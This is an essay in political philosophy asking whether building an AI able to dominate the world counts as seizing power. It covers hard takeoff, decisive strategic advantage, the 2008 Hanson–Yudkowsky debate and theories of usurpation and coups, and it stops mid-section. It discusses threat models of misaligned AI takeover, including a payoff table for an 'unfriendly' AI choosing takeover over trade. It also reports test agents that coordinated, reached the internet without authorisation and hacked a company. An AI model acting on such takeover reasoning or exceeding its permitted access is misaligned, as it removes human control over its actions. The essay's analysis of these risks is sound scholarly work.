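# Does building an AI that could dominate the world amount to seizing power?

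## Hard takeoff, decisive advantage and the question they raise

Some AI researchers expect that AI systems will one day improve themselves so quickly that whoever directs the leading system could overrule every government, company and army on Earth. If one company built such a system first, it would have enormous power over people who never agreed to it. Whether the company would thereby have seized power, even if it meant well and never gave an order, is a question of political philosophy as much as computer science. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this question in 2008, when no AI system was close to making it a practical concern.

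The underlying technical idea is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research better still. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any human could design even cleverer machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. "Unquestionably" was too strong, because according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the explosion may not happen if new ideas get harder to find as research advances, or if the process runs short of something AI cannot supply.

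A hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI in hours to months, too fast for rivals or governments to respond. In a slow takeoff the same rise takes years or decades, giving others time to copy the technology, regulate it, bargain or object.

### A lead of eight weeks

Suppose a fictional company, Halden, has an AI eight weeks ahead of its nearest rival's. Normally, such a lead would bring some good press and a few customers. Then Halden's AI becomes able to do all of the company's research by itself. Suppose, again with invented figures, that research runs at ten times the old pace for two weeks, a hundred times for the next two, and a thousand times for two more. In those six weeks, Halden makes over forty years of progress at the old rate, while its rival makes six weeks of progress and is still two weeks from the point where Halden's research began to speed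 up.

Halden is still eight weeks ahead of its rival. But if Halden instructed it to, its system could now break into the rival's data centres, outbid the rival for chips or persuade a government to shut it down, so the rival can catch up only if Halden lets it. Cunningham and colleagues warn more generally that small differences in technical skill between firms could lead to large differences in power over the world.

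The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this position a decisive strategic advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defines it as "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). Under this definition, an actor has the advantage if it could dominate the world, whether or not it does. What counts as decisive also depends on the period. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The same entry adds that domination may be much harder to achieve than the ability to threaten destruction. For example, a state with nuclear missiles can ruin its enemies without being able to rule them.

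Bostrom's *Superintelligence* also uses the term singleton for a world order with only one effective decision-making agency at the highest level. The term is neutral, since a tyrant or a democratic world government could be a singleton. Halden has a decisive advantage at the end of its six weeks, but there is no singleton yet because Halden has not made its decisions binding on anyone.

Rich companies have had large leads before, and none came to rule the world. One reason is that rulers have always depended on soldiers, police, officials and taxpayers, any of whom might refuse. In *These Parchment Barriers*, an essay written in his own name while at OpenAI, Dean Ball argues that autonomous weapons and an automated bureaucracy could end this dependence. A developer (the company, state project or group that builds and directs the AI) would then need far fewer people to go along with its plans.

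### Building, holding and using

Halden's conduct can be judged at three stages. While it is *building* the system, the question is whether working towards a power to overrule everybody already counts as seizing it, or is only preparation, or perhaps just ordinary business with a large side effect. Once the takeoff is over, Halden is *holding* the advantage. It has given no orders and everyone else goes about their lives, though they now do so at Halden's discretion. Is an unused option to dominate already power over other people? *Using* the advantage means shutting the rival down, dictating terms to a parliament, or imposing a cure or a peace that nobody voted for. The question is then whether good aims or good results can excuse the act.

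Seizing power means, roughly, gaining control over others by one's own deliberate act and without their authorisation. Most people would readily apply the phrase to the last stage. The disagreement is about the earlier two.

The stages are less separate in practice than in theory. The rival's climb begins two weeks after Halden's ends, and if nobody interferes, the rival may acquire a system just as dangerous to Halden. A company that wanted only to keep its advantage would therefore have a motive to use it at least once, against its competitor.

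### Whose power it would be

All of this assumes that the AI does what Halden intends, which researchers call being aligned. Otherwise, the advantage would not belong to Halden. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* also starts by assuming that AI reliably does what its operators want, and identifies the danger as the immense power this would give them.

If the assumption fails, the AI has the power and Halden has lost it along with everybody else. Halden may still have attempted a seizure, but what it has done to the world is closer to recklessness than to usurpation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore list takeover by misaligned AI and misuse of aligned AI as distinct catastrophic risks. They add that reducing the first risk may increase the second, because an AI that never disobeys is a better instrument for a usurper.

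Nobody can assume in 2026 that AI systems will obey. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) recounts how roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another, but instead coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

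In an intermediate case, the developer deliberately lets its AI take charge. Critics have begun to call this plan "handoverism", and the blogger thezvi, in *Being Against Handoverism*, asks how far the plans of Anthropic and other AI companies amount to it. Some in the industry reject it, including Alexandr Wang, who heads AI at Meta and wrote that nobody should be "okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", as Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. A developer that handed over control would no longer rule, but it would have chosen what ruled everyone else, still without authorisation.

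### How near the premise is in late 2026

AI companies have started to publish figures on how much of their own research AI performs. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, collect several of them. At Anthropic, the share of approved code written by AI rose from the low single digits of percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI reports that AI assists in practically all parts of the company. Cunningham and colleagues cite the company's July 2026 statement that the share of research computing power spent running AI coders internally had grown a hundredfold in six months.

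These are the companies' own numbers, and they measure activity such as writing code, which is not the same as making discoveries. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

What matters for takeoff is whether the loop is strong enough to speed itself up with no growth in staff or computing power. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration and derive a condition for it. They multiply three quantities, each an elasticity or a ratio of growth rates, and the product has to exceed 1:

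(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to better algorithms) > 1

They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research resources have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the last term at 6.5 using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score of model capability, meaning that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the score. The middle term therefore has to be larger than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive.

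Cunningham and colleagues approximate that middle term because almost no direct evidence on it exists. Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores sixteen index points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and a fourfold gain over sixteen points is about 9% a point. By this estimate the loop is too weak to sustain itself, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop weaker still. But 9% is an average over a period in which the effect was probably growing, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

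Chan and colleagues agree that the threshold still lies ahead. They also consider the period after AI research is fully automated, when a company's computing power might run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. Whether progress then speeds up depends on *r*, the returns to research effort. If *r* is above 1, progress speeds up because the AI research workforce grows faster than new ideas become harder to find. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill had earlier estimated *r* in three subfields of AI, with central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half, and a year's worth of today's progress would take five weeks.

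Several obstacles could slow or stall the loop. Experiments need computing power, and the evidence on whether a shortage would stall the loop is mixed. Some tasks may be hard to automate, and data may run short in fields such as biology, where real-world feedback is slow. Training a leading model can take three months or more. Training time is the strongest objection to a hard takeoff in the strict sense, because Halden's whole climb would be over before one such training run had finished. The climb would therefore have to come from repeated improvements to an existing model. A year and a half is also slower than the scenario requires, although the pace would still be rising at the end of that period.

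Expert opinion moved towards shorter timescales in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer and that recursive self-improvement was starting across the industry (quoted in rahulxyz, *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, 2026). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, announced in the title of its November update that the explosion looks set for 2027 "after all" (cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026). Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and was until this year head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, expects much faster gains within a year or two (Christiano and Wiblin, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him, summarised his view as a one-in-three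 chance of AI able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down (reproduced in thezvi, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, 2026).

These are judgements by well-placed people, and the measurements do not yet support them. Christiano's judgement supports the speed in the Halden story, but it is awkward evidence for the story as a whole because he mainly fears that the developers would lose control of what they had built.

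### Whether a lead would be decisive

The leader in a fast takeoff could still be unable to dominate the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in capability gives its owner a decisive advantage. A very advanced AI might defeat an opponent equipped with today's systems but fail against one only slightly behind, so the leader might need to be fifteen steps ahead instead of one. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons, and factories and robots improve more slowly than software.

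Competitors can also act to close the gap. They can imitate a model by training their own on its answers, which is called distillation. States can steal the model outright, since experts generally place AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five means holding off the best-resourced states. A state that expects to be at a rival's mercy also has strong reasons to resort to sabotage or even missile strikes on data centres.

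These doubts are strong if the takeoff is slow, but weaker if it is fast. In Halden's six weeks, imitators would have nothing to work with if the company kept its new system in-house, and saboteurs would first have to notice what was happening. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use such systems internally first, and that extensive automation could take place unseen. Theft is a more serious obstacle, because a thief with enough computing power could use the stolen model to keep improving it. Even so, if a foreign state stole the model, most of humanity would face two powers it had not authorised. A slow takeoff also does not guarantee that no one will gain a decisive advantage. The EA Forum's (2020) reading list on the subject includes a 2019 post by Daniel Kokotajlo titled *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*.

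*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post for the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. This assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what its controllers intend. Without those assumptions, the chance would be lower unless the same outcome is more likely when they fail. The post gives wide ranges, and its estimate combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were also gut estimates, so the figure is best read as one informed person's view that the danger is substantial.

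Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company come to about 8%, mainly because a company has to get past its own government, which can see it growing too strong and has the means to stop it. Most of the risk involves a head of government, and the two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic leader who joins forces with a leading AI company. On these estimates, Halden acting alone is the less likely danger. A president's support would remove its greatest obstacle, but the president could not consent for the rest of the world.

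## The 2008 dispute between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky

In late 2008 Hanson, who taught at George Mason University, and Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, both wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias, where they argued for several weeks about how fast AI would improve. They also argued, in a few posts and the comments underneath, about whether building an AI that could dominate the world would be an attack on everyone else. Neither man set out his whole view on that question in one place.

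Part of the disagreement was about how much a leading developer would still need other people. Hanson (2008), in *Dreams of Autarky*, doubted that automation would make producers self-sufficient, because each group could specialise in part of the work and supply the others. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI project could get far ahead of the rest of the economy. A developer that could make everything itself would no longer need to keep suppliers willing to work with it.

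### "Total Tech Wars"

On 27 November Yudkowsky imagined a state that gets "ems" one day before its rivals. An em, or brain emulation, is a software copy of a human brain that thinks faster than the original on fast enough hardware. If the state also had advanced nanotechnology, its emulated researchers might be working at a hundred thousand times human speed within an hour and a million times within two. The state could publish its methods so that everyone kept up, but it would have to trust that no partner was hiding a trick that made its own ems ten times faster. Carl Shulman, commenting on the debate, doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the situation would leave such a technology in a private company's hands. He added that a state with a lead could disarm the world's dictatorships.

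Hanson worried about the way people were discussing such stories. In *Total Tech Wars*, two days later, he pointed out that a new technology usually makes the world richer, but that some people gain more than others and a few lose. Anyone who wants to can therefore describe it as a conflict, and any conflict as a total war. Hanson characterised total war by one side's belief that the enemy is totally committed to total victory, that surrender is unacceptable, and that one side's gain is always the other's loss. A side that believes this may conclude that it must never cooperate, must allow little dissent or luxury, and must put everything it has into growing and fighting.

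Such beliefs can be self-fulfilling. If Halden thinks its rival will crush it given the chance, it will stop sharing research and prepare to strike first. The rival will notice and do the same, which makes both of their beliefs true. Hanson wrote that a total war exists "exactly when any substantial group believes it exists". Such a war need not involve shooting, because the best strategy may be to grow quietly and turn wealth into military power only at the end.

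Hanson admitted that brain emulations, or "ems", could make one group enormously rich if the last breakthrough in modelling brains came when computers were already cheap. He also admitted that the group might turn its wealth into an overwhelming military advantage, and that people with good reason to expect this might have to fight too. But he saw no special reason why ems would make war likely. He argued that most conflicts in modern societies take place within systems of peace and property, where the winners seldom do others much harm by spending their gains. He hoped that em companies would seek profits in the ordinary way and let themselves become dependent on one another. He also asked people to be careful how they talked, since governments have wasted a lot of money on technology races and tend to overestimate the advantage of coming first.

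This is a good argument against assuming the worst about a rival. It is a weaker argument that the worst cannot happen, because peace and property depend on somebody who can enforce them. Courts protect small companies from large ones only as long as the large ones cannot overrule the courts, and Halden could overrule them after its takeoff. Hanson's best answer is a claim about technology, that no company will ever be in Halden's position.

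### Smooth, steep or full of cliffs

Yudkowsky disliked Hanson's label, saying that talk of total war might itself spark violence. His own term was "winner take all", which he said implied no fighting. In a comment on Hanson's post, he then described three possible "landscapes" for a technology.

In a smooth landscape, nobody pulls far ahead even if all the developers keep their discoveries to themselves. In a steep one, a developer that keeps its discoveries secret can use each to make the next one sooner, until compound growth puts it too far ahead to catch. If the developers share, however, the leader controls only a small part of the total progress and cannot dominate the rest. In a landscape with cliffs, sharing is not enough to prevent domination. The developers might be level one day, and the next day one of them makes a discovery that gives it the option of taking over the world.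 Or one developer might leave the sharing agreement, keep reading what the others publish and add private improvements.

Yudkowsky argued that predictions of war can be self-fulfilling only in a steep landscape, where the outcome depends on whether people share. He thought the landscape was probably steep for nanotechnology and had cliffs for AI. If so, calmer language would not remove the danger, and escaping it would take a special effort that might fail.

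The classification also affects who is responsible for a decisive advantage, though neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky discussed this. In a steep landscape, a developer gains such an advantage only because it chose not to share. If publishing its methods in the first week would have let the rival keep up, Halden cannot blame its dominance on the nature of the technology. It would have a better excuse on a cliff, unless it had left a sharing agreement to get ahead.

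Yudkowsky argued at length elsewhere that AI improves in sudden jumps, but in this comment he only asserted it. Hanson replied that people can make anything winner-take-all just by expecting others to treat it that way. He wrote that Yudkowsky would need "a damn good additional argument" to show that AI was far more winner-take-all than any earlier technology.

### Having an option and taking it

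Yudkowsky's longer reply, *Singletons Rule OK*, appeared on 30 November. He now defined a winner-take-all technology as one that tends, other things being equal, to leave some local group or system with the *option* of becoming a singleton. He wrote that this option comes from the technology and is "not a moral stance". Having the option doesn't determine whether anyone takes it or what they do afterwards, and they might shoot people or let them starve. But he thought it possible to build an AI that, given the option, would not kill people, tell them how to live or even secretly meddle in their lives.

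The distinction between having a decisive advantage and using it first appears here in the debate. It is sound but limited. A doctor who could poison a patient has not poisoned anyone, but the claim that the option is "not a moral stance" applies only to what the technology can do. Someone still has to decide to build it, just as someone has to decide to build a bomb even though it is a fact that uranium can fuel one.

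For a badly made AI, Yudkowsky thought, having the option and taking it would come to the same thing. He imagined an "unfriendly" AI, roughly one whose goals leave no room for human welfare, which has nanotechnology when nobody else does. Yudkowsky gave it a choice between two payoffs:

| The AI's choice | Value to the AI |
|---|---|
| Share its technology and trade | 10 |
| Take over the universe | 1,000 |

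He expected it to choose the 1,000. The numbers are invented, but they show that the conclusion depends heavily on how well everyone else can hit back. If a failed takeover were worth nothing to the AI, trying would beat trading whenever the chance of success was above 1%. If failure left it 1,000 worse off, perhaps because people would destroy it, the AI would need slightly better than even odds. Hanson agreed that an AI that saw itself in a total war would fight instead of trading, but complained that Yudkowsky had not yet defined "unfriendly".

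The developer, Halden, can say that it has an option it has not taken only if the AI waits for Halden's decision. An AI of the kind Yudkowsky feared would not wait, so Halden would have made its last real choice when it built the AI.

Yudkowsky preferred a singleton to the alternative, which he called "obviously abhorrent". He expected that without a central authority, many powerful parties would spend vast resources defending themselves and race one another for the rest of the universe, and that nobody could stop one of them from torturing captive minds in private. He thought such an authority could also arise without a takeover. If AI improved too slowly for one, he would try to have ems set up a constitution that gave supreme control to a majority vote. Hanson replied that people might well want a singleton if they could choose what kind they got, but he worried about the war it might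 take to create one.

### "A declaration of total war"

Yudkowsky asked Hanson what he would do if a winner-take-all scenario turned out to be real. Hanson answered that if he knew he was in a total war he would fight, for himself or for those who most shared his values. Yudkowsky thought the sensible response would be to look for a way to avoid the war. Hanson then made the accusation at the centre of the dispute, writing that telling the world you are building an AI and plan for it to take over after its takeoff sounds "like a declaration of total war on the rest of the world".

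He did not set out his premises, but the accusation seems to need these:

1. The developer plans for its AI to take over the world, and says so.
2. A takeover would overrule people who have not agreed to it.
3. To announce that you will overrule people without their agreement is to declare war on them.

Hanson also conceded that the developer might gather as large a coalition as it could and design the AI not to favour itself or its allies. He allowed that it might reasonably feel its hand was forced, because other projects would take over the world if it did not. Hanson said that, given Yudkowsky's assumptions, he might well join the coalition himself, though the takeover still sounded like total war to him.

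None of these concessions contradicts the premises. A larger coalition leaves fewer people to overrule, but there will be some unless everybody joins. An impartial AI may treat those people well after the takeover, but they never agreed to it. Being forced to act is an excuse, and people need excuses only for things that would otherwise be wrong. Hanson therefore seems to have believed that building an AI that could dominate the world could be justified but would still be a declaration of war on the world.

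Yudkowsky disputed the third premise. He wrote that anyone fighting a total war should at some point at least stab someone in the throat, which his project had not done, and he asked how writing a computer program was a declaration of war. He then compared his own position with Hanson's description of total war. He did consider surrender to "the world" unacceptable. But he did not think every dealing with the world was zero-sum, he cooperated with it each time he shopped at a supermarket, he liked both dissent and luxury, and he was not putting all his resources into a fight. He concluded that if Hanson was using his words consistently, the accusation was false.

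Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about the definition, because he held few of the beliefs that Hanson had listed. His demand for a stabbing is less convincing. Hanson had already written that one side in a total war may grow quietly and convert its resources into military power for a final blow, and an AI project that harms nobody before its takeoff could be doing this. Buying groceries also proves little, since people plotting a coup do it too. The lack of victims shows that a developer has not used an advantage, but not whether building one with a plan to use it is already hostile.

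The first premise also limits the accusation more than either man noticed, because Hanson was talking about a developer that plans a takeover and announces it. A company that expects only to sell software has done neither, even if it ends up with the same system.

Hanson answered that he was not very interested in which English words fitted best, and asked Yudkowsky to imagine a person stepping on an ant. The person may not be trying hard and would hardly call it total war, but an ant that understood the situation might. Hanson made his main point by changing the story. If the person shows that he means to squash the ant and greatly underestimates what it can do in return, he could get badly hurt. Similarly, if new AIs cannot easily take over the world, projects that say theirs will could cause "serious and harmful conflict".

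This is a persuasive warning to boastful developers, because a government does not have to be right about a company's prospects to sabotage its data centres. But the warning applies to a world in which the takeover would fail, and in a real hard takeoff the ant cannot fight back. A developer could also follow Hanson's advice by working in secret, which would leave everyone else with even less chance to object. Hanson mentioned only in passing the ordinary ant, stepped on by somebody who bears it no ill will, but that ant better illustrates what people would face in a hard takeoff. It also answers Yudkowsky's point about stabbing, because one side can lose everything without the other feeling any hostility.

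### Dividing the pie

Hanson returned to the argument on 9 December in *Two Visions of Heritage*, where he described the AI Yudkowsky hoped for as "a God to rule us all", made by a small team of geniuses to love whatever they wanted it to love. Yudkowsky replied two days later in *What I Think, If Not Why*. He argued that a friendly AI should act on what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, the idea behind his "coherent extrapolated volition", and that its makers should not give it their own values. He also said it was unfair to call this a total war on humanity.

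Hanson was not persuaded, and wrote in the comments on *What I Think, If Not Why* that "even very meta loves are loves", meaning that a wish for everyone's wishes to count is still one person's wish. He argued that many people would not be grateful to live under an AI built on that wish, and would see the attempt to create one as an act of war. Yudkowsky answered that a person who voluntarily splits a pie into three shares is not on the same moral level as one who seizes the whole pie, even though each is doing what he values. He added that, by Hanson's reasoning, George Washington was "just a tyrant who wanted democracy", and choosing not to control people would be a way of controlling them.

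Hanson objected to one party taking control of a decision that affects everyone, and Yudkowsky replied that the benefits would be shared fairly. Fair shares are certainly better than none, but they don't settle Hanson's objection. Suppose three people find a pie, and one of them locks the other two out of the kitchen, cuts it into equal thirds and passes two slices through the window. The others have all the pie they were entitled to, but they can still object to being shut out of the decision.

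Washington is a complicated case too, because a man can sincerely want democracy and still use force on people who reject his version of it. One reader of *What I Think, If Not Why* pointed out that Washington led a violent war of secession, helped replace the Articles of Confederation, unlawfully in the reader's view, and then crushed a rebellion of farmers against the new government.

### "Not Taking Over the World"

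Yudkowsky returned to the accusation on 15 December in *Not Taking Over the World*. He observed that if you assume a hard takeoff and a developer skilled enough to choose the AI's goals, it is quite hard to think of a way *not* to take over the world. He was also answering Hanson, who had suggested in *Distrusting Drama* that Yudkowsky was lowering his standards for vague abstractions because they led to dramatic claims. Yudkowsky replied that he saw no final battle of good against evil. In the story he told himself, the enemy was the builder, who was likely to destroy the world by mistake.

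Yudkowsky then asked Hanson what he would do, so as not to take over the world, if someone handed him unlimited power. Yudkowsky pointed out that doing nothing is also a choice, since someone who could cure every disease and does nothing leaves the sick to stay sick. He accepted that a person who does not trust himself not to destroy the world is right to leave the power alone, and that murderers remain responsible for their own murders. He wrote that calling inaction a takeover "seems to stretch the ordinary meaning of the phrase", but that doing nothing would not be the best thing to do.

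As for what he would do himself, Yudkowsky mostly listed excuses he would not accept from anyone. In his view, people with unlimited power have no need to crush their enemies, so they must treat them with the utmost consideration. They cannot claim they have to watch or restrain others to prevent a rebellion, and anyone who does so is "simply a tyrant who enjoys power". Nor can they say that they had no choice, or that they wanted to help but couldn't. They are also responsible if they leave the decision to others. Their only remaining excuse for not helping is that they *shouldn't*, which Yudkowsky thought was harder to establish.

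Yudkowsky had been more definite four days earlier. He pictured a good superintelligence that would set up a world with better rules, fade into the background like the laws of nature, and finally vanish when nobody needed it any longer. But he added that he must not program this picture into an AI, because it was only his own.

These are strict standards for using power, and most usurpers in history would fail them. They also weaken the reassurance Yudkowsky offered in November, when he said that having the option to rule the world is different from taking it. He now held that someone who has the option and does not use it to help needs a good reason. Both claims can be true, but the distinction will not much reassure people who fear a developer's power if the developer thinks it has a duty to act.

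Hanson replied with his own story, in which a ring of power lies on a pedestal with a dozen people around it, and whoever grabs it first becomes invincible. If they could not make a deal and someone was about to take the ring, Hanson would grab it if he thought he would use it better than that person. He accepted that the others might consider this an act of war and might kill him before he reached it. Once he had the ring, he would think very carefully and look for good advice. Yudkowsky complained that this avoided his question of what Hanson would do with a ring that somebody had already handed to him.

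Yudkowsky's version makes the power a gift, which leaves out what Hanson had objected to, namely how the power is acquired. Someone who is given unlimited power and doesn't use it has plausibly seized nothing, but Halden spent years and a great deal of money building its system. Halden's power is also limited, and with a rival close behind, it can plead necessity in a way that Yudkowsky's imaginary ruler cannot.

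By the end of the exchange, Hanson said he was not dissatisfied with Yudkowsky's plans for such a ring and approved of his working on them. His remaining objection was that if too many people overestimated the chance of needing the plans, they would neglect other problems.

### Facts, words and morals

The largest disagreement was about speed. Hanson estimated that Yudkowsky's scenario required an AI's capability to grow by over twenty orders of magnitude in roughly a week. Yudkowsky replied that this was too much for any stage but the last. He expected some years of work to bring the AI to a critical point, then growth of two to six orders of magnitude before it had nanotechnology, and more after that. He also said that his argument would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years. Hanson remarked that if people could see the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it.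 Yudkowsky answered that projects had kept secrets for two years before. A reader of *What I Think, If Not Why* thought secrecy might hardly be necessary, because an accelerating AI would look unimpressive for most of its takeoff. Another noted that a longer takeoff would give other projects more time to begin their own.

The two-year case deserves more attention today than it got in 2008, because the estimates that Chan and colleagues used are closer to two years than to one week. Governments might notice in that time, and a developer bent on a takeover would have to plan for their resistance. A two-year takeover would therefore look much more like a war than a one-week takeover would. The one-week takeover might involve no fighting, but only because nobody else had time to respond.

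The two men also made different predictions about a world without a singleton. Hanson expected ordinary people to keep some limited property, such as land, because ems or AIs would want to keep the peace among themselves. The owners would get only a tiny fraction of total income, but that would be plenty to live on in such a rich world. Yudkowsky feared that AIs would find it easy to coordinate and cut humans out of the legal system. This disagreement still cannot be settled. If Yudkowsky is right, people could lose control of their lives even if no single developer took it from them, so preventing a singleton would not be enough to protect them.

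The dispute over "total war" was largely about wording. Hanson's complaint would be just as strong if the phrase were replaced with "an attempt to gain control over people who have not agreed to it", but Yudkowsky's points about supermarkets and luxury would no longer be relevant.

That leaves a moral disagreement over whether a fair and impartial aim answers the objection of people who were not consulted. Yudkowsky thought it largely did, while Hanson thought many of those people would still see the developer as an enemy. Hanson's case is incomplete because people can be wrong about who is attacking them, and he never said when their fear would be justified. He also never said how much agreement a developer would need before it stopped being an aggressor, since "as large a coalition as possible" sets no minimum size.

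Yudkowsky explained what a good developer would aim for, but not what entitled it to decide for everyone or how outsiders could tell it from a bad one. He had warned in December that good intentions are common and "cheap". Both men discussed taking over the world without saying exactly what would count as doing so.

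## What counts as seizing power

Older writers on politics could decide what counted as seizing power more easily than Hanson and Yudkowsky can, because the older writers usually discussed power that already belonged to someone. When a usurper took a throne, for example, people knew who it had belonged to.

### Usurpers and tyrants

In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), the English philosopher John Locke distinguished usurpation from tyranny. Usurpation is "the exercise of power, which another hath a right to", while tyranny is the exercise of power "beyond right", which nobody could be entitled to. A colonel who locks up the elected president and then governs within the president's constitutional powers is a usurper. An elected president who jails people without trial is a tyrant, and the colonel would be both if he did the same.

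Halden does not fit neatly under either heading. Nobody has a right to overrule every government on Earth, so Halden has no predecessor to depose, and its power as a whole looks like the kind that Locke thought nobody could rightly hold. But other people have the right to make many of the decisions Halden could now make. The Norwegian parliament has a right to set Norwegian taxes, and a nurse in Lagos has a right to choose where she works. A company that can make both decisions for them has usurped many smaller powers at once.

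Locke's wording also leaves it unclear when a usurpation happens. In one chapter he calls it the "exercise" of another's power, but in the chapter on usurpation in the *Second Treatise of Government* he says it happens when someone "is got into the possession of what another has right to". If usurpation requires exercise, Halden cannot usurp power until it gives an order, but it may do so earlier if possession is enough. Ordinary speech favours possession. If the colonel has the palace, the army and the television station by Monday night and plans to issue his first decree on Tuesday, most people would say he seized power on Monday.

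### Coups, fast and slow

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) worry that one person or a small group could use AI "to seize control of a sovereign state", an act they call "wholly illegitimate". They think the danger grows if AI replaces the officials and soldiers who might have refused to help, if it secretly serves one person, or if only a few people can use the most capable systems.

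This description covers the obvious cases, but it depends mostly on the word "illegitimate", which they do not apply consistently. In a footnote they imagine an AI company that earns trillions of dollars, grows faster than the country around it and buys most of what there is to own, until it is effectively the government. They write that such a company "might never need to be violent, break the law, or even take illegitimate actions", yet they call this a way to seize power. If every seizure of power is wholly illegitimate, a company that does nothing illegitimate cannot have seized power, so they must be using "seize power" in two different senses.

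In the podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson told Daniel Filan that there are two kinds of coup. A military coup is a "sudden abrupt and illegal shift of power". In an executive coup, someone who already leads the country gradually fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changes the law. Observers eventually conclude that the old order has gone, though they may disagree about when it ended. Davidson's example is Venezuela, which was a healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century but was widely regarded as authoritarian by 2020.

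Seizing power need not be sudden, illegal or violent. It happened gradually in Venezuela, and a leader can stay within the law by rewriting it first. Davidson points out that coups often happen without bloodshed, so Yudkowsky's requirement that an aggressor should at least have stabbed somebody would exclude quite a few generals who seized power.

### Four candidate conditions

That leaves four features that a seizure of power might need:

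1. Someone gains control over other people.
2. They gain it by a deliberate act.
3. The other people have not authorised it.
4. The other people cannot reverse it.

Seizing power requires gaining some control, which here means being able to settle matters that are other people's to decide, whether or not they agree. A plotter who keeps a cellar full of rifles may be dangerous, but storing them does not give him control over anyone.

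The need for a deliberate act is clearest when someone gains power by accident. Imagine a chemist who is looking for a better battery and discovers a weapon that no army can defend against. She could now dictate terms to the world, but it would be odd to say that she had seized power. It would no longer be odd if she then hid her notebook and started drafting her terms. Similarly, finding a wallet is not theft, but keeping it may well be if the owner's address is inside. The deliberate act can therefore be keeping power as well as getting it. The chemist also deserves some time to decide what to do, because publishing the recipe could be worse than keeping it secret.

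To count as seizing power, a gain in power must also be unauthorised. A politician who wins an election gains control over millions of people, and she may have planned it since she was at school, but she differs from a plotter because the voters had a say. It is hard to say what would count as authorisation from the whole world, but silence would not. Davidson describes a theory from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, on which a military coup succeeds once soldiers believe that all the other soldiers have accepted it. Each keeps quiet because the rest do, so a general can end up in charge of an army that mostly dislikes him. People who have never heard of Halden's research have agreed to even less than those soldiers.

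Authority to do one thing also doesn't include authority to do another. Halden may have a business licence, planning permission for its data centres and the support of its shareholders. But the officials and shareholders involved did not give it permission to overrule the Norwegian parliament, and most of them had no authority to give that permission.

The fourth feature, that nobody can undo the change, is not necessary. Davidson mentions a military coup in Ghana after which the soldiers eventually handed power back because so much of society was unhappy with how they governed, but it was still a coup. Permanence makes a seizure much worse, and Davidson warns that AI could prevent such a reversal by doing the jobs of people who refuse to cooperate. Reversibility also affects how much control someone has. If voters can easily take a power back next week, whoever holds it has little control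 over them.

Under the first three conditions, a developer seizes power when it deliberately gains or keeps control over other people, without their authorisation, in matters that are theirs to decide.

Under this definition, a seizure can be justified. If a bus driver faints and a passenger grabs the wheel, the passenger has seized control of the bus but was right to do so. Calling an act a seizure means that it needs a justification. Hanson accepted in 2008 that what he called a war on the world might be justified.

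The definition gives these results in four simple cases:

| Case | Control over others? | Deliberate? | Unauthorised? | Seizure of power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plotter stockpiles rifles | Not yet | Yes | Yes | No, though it may lead to an attempt |
| A chemist stumbles on an irresistible weapon | Yes | Not at first | Yes | Only if she chooses to keep the power |
| A firm outgrows everyone by honest trade | Perhaps, in the end | Partly | Partly | Unclear |
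| A developer plans for dominance and achieves it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The honest firm is the hardest of these cases, and many AI companies would say they resemble it. American judges have argued about a smaller version of the problem for more than a century.

### A monopoly "thrust upon" its owner

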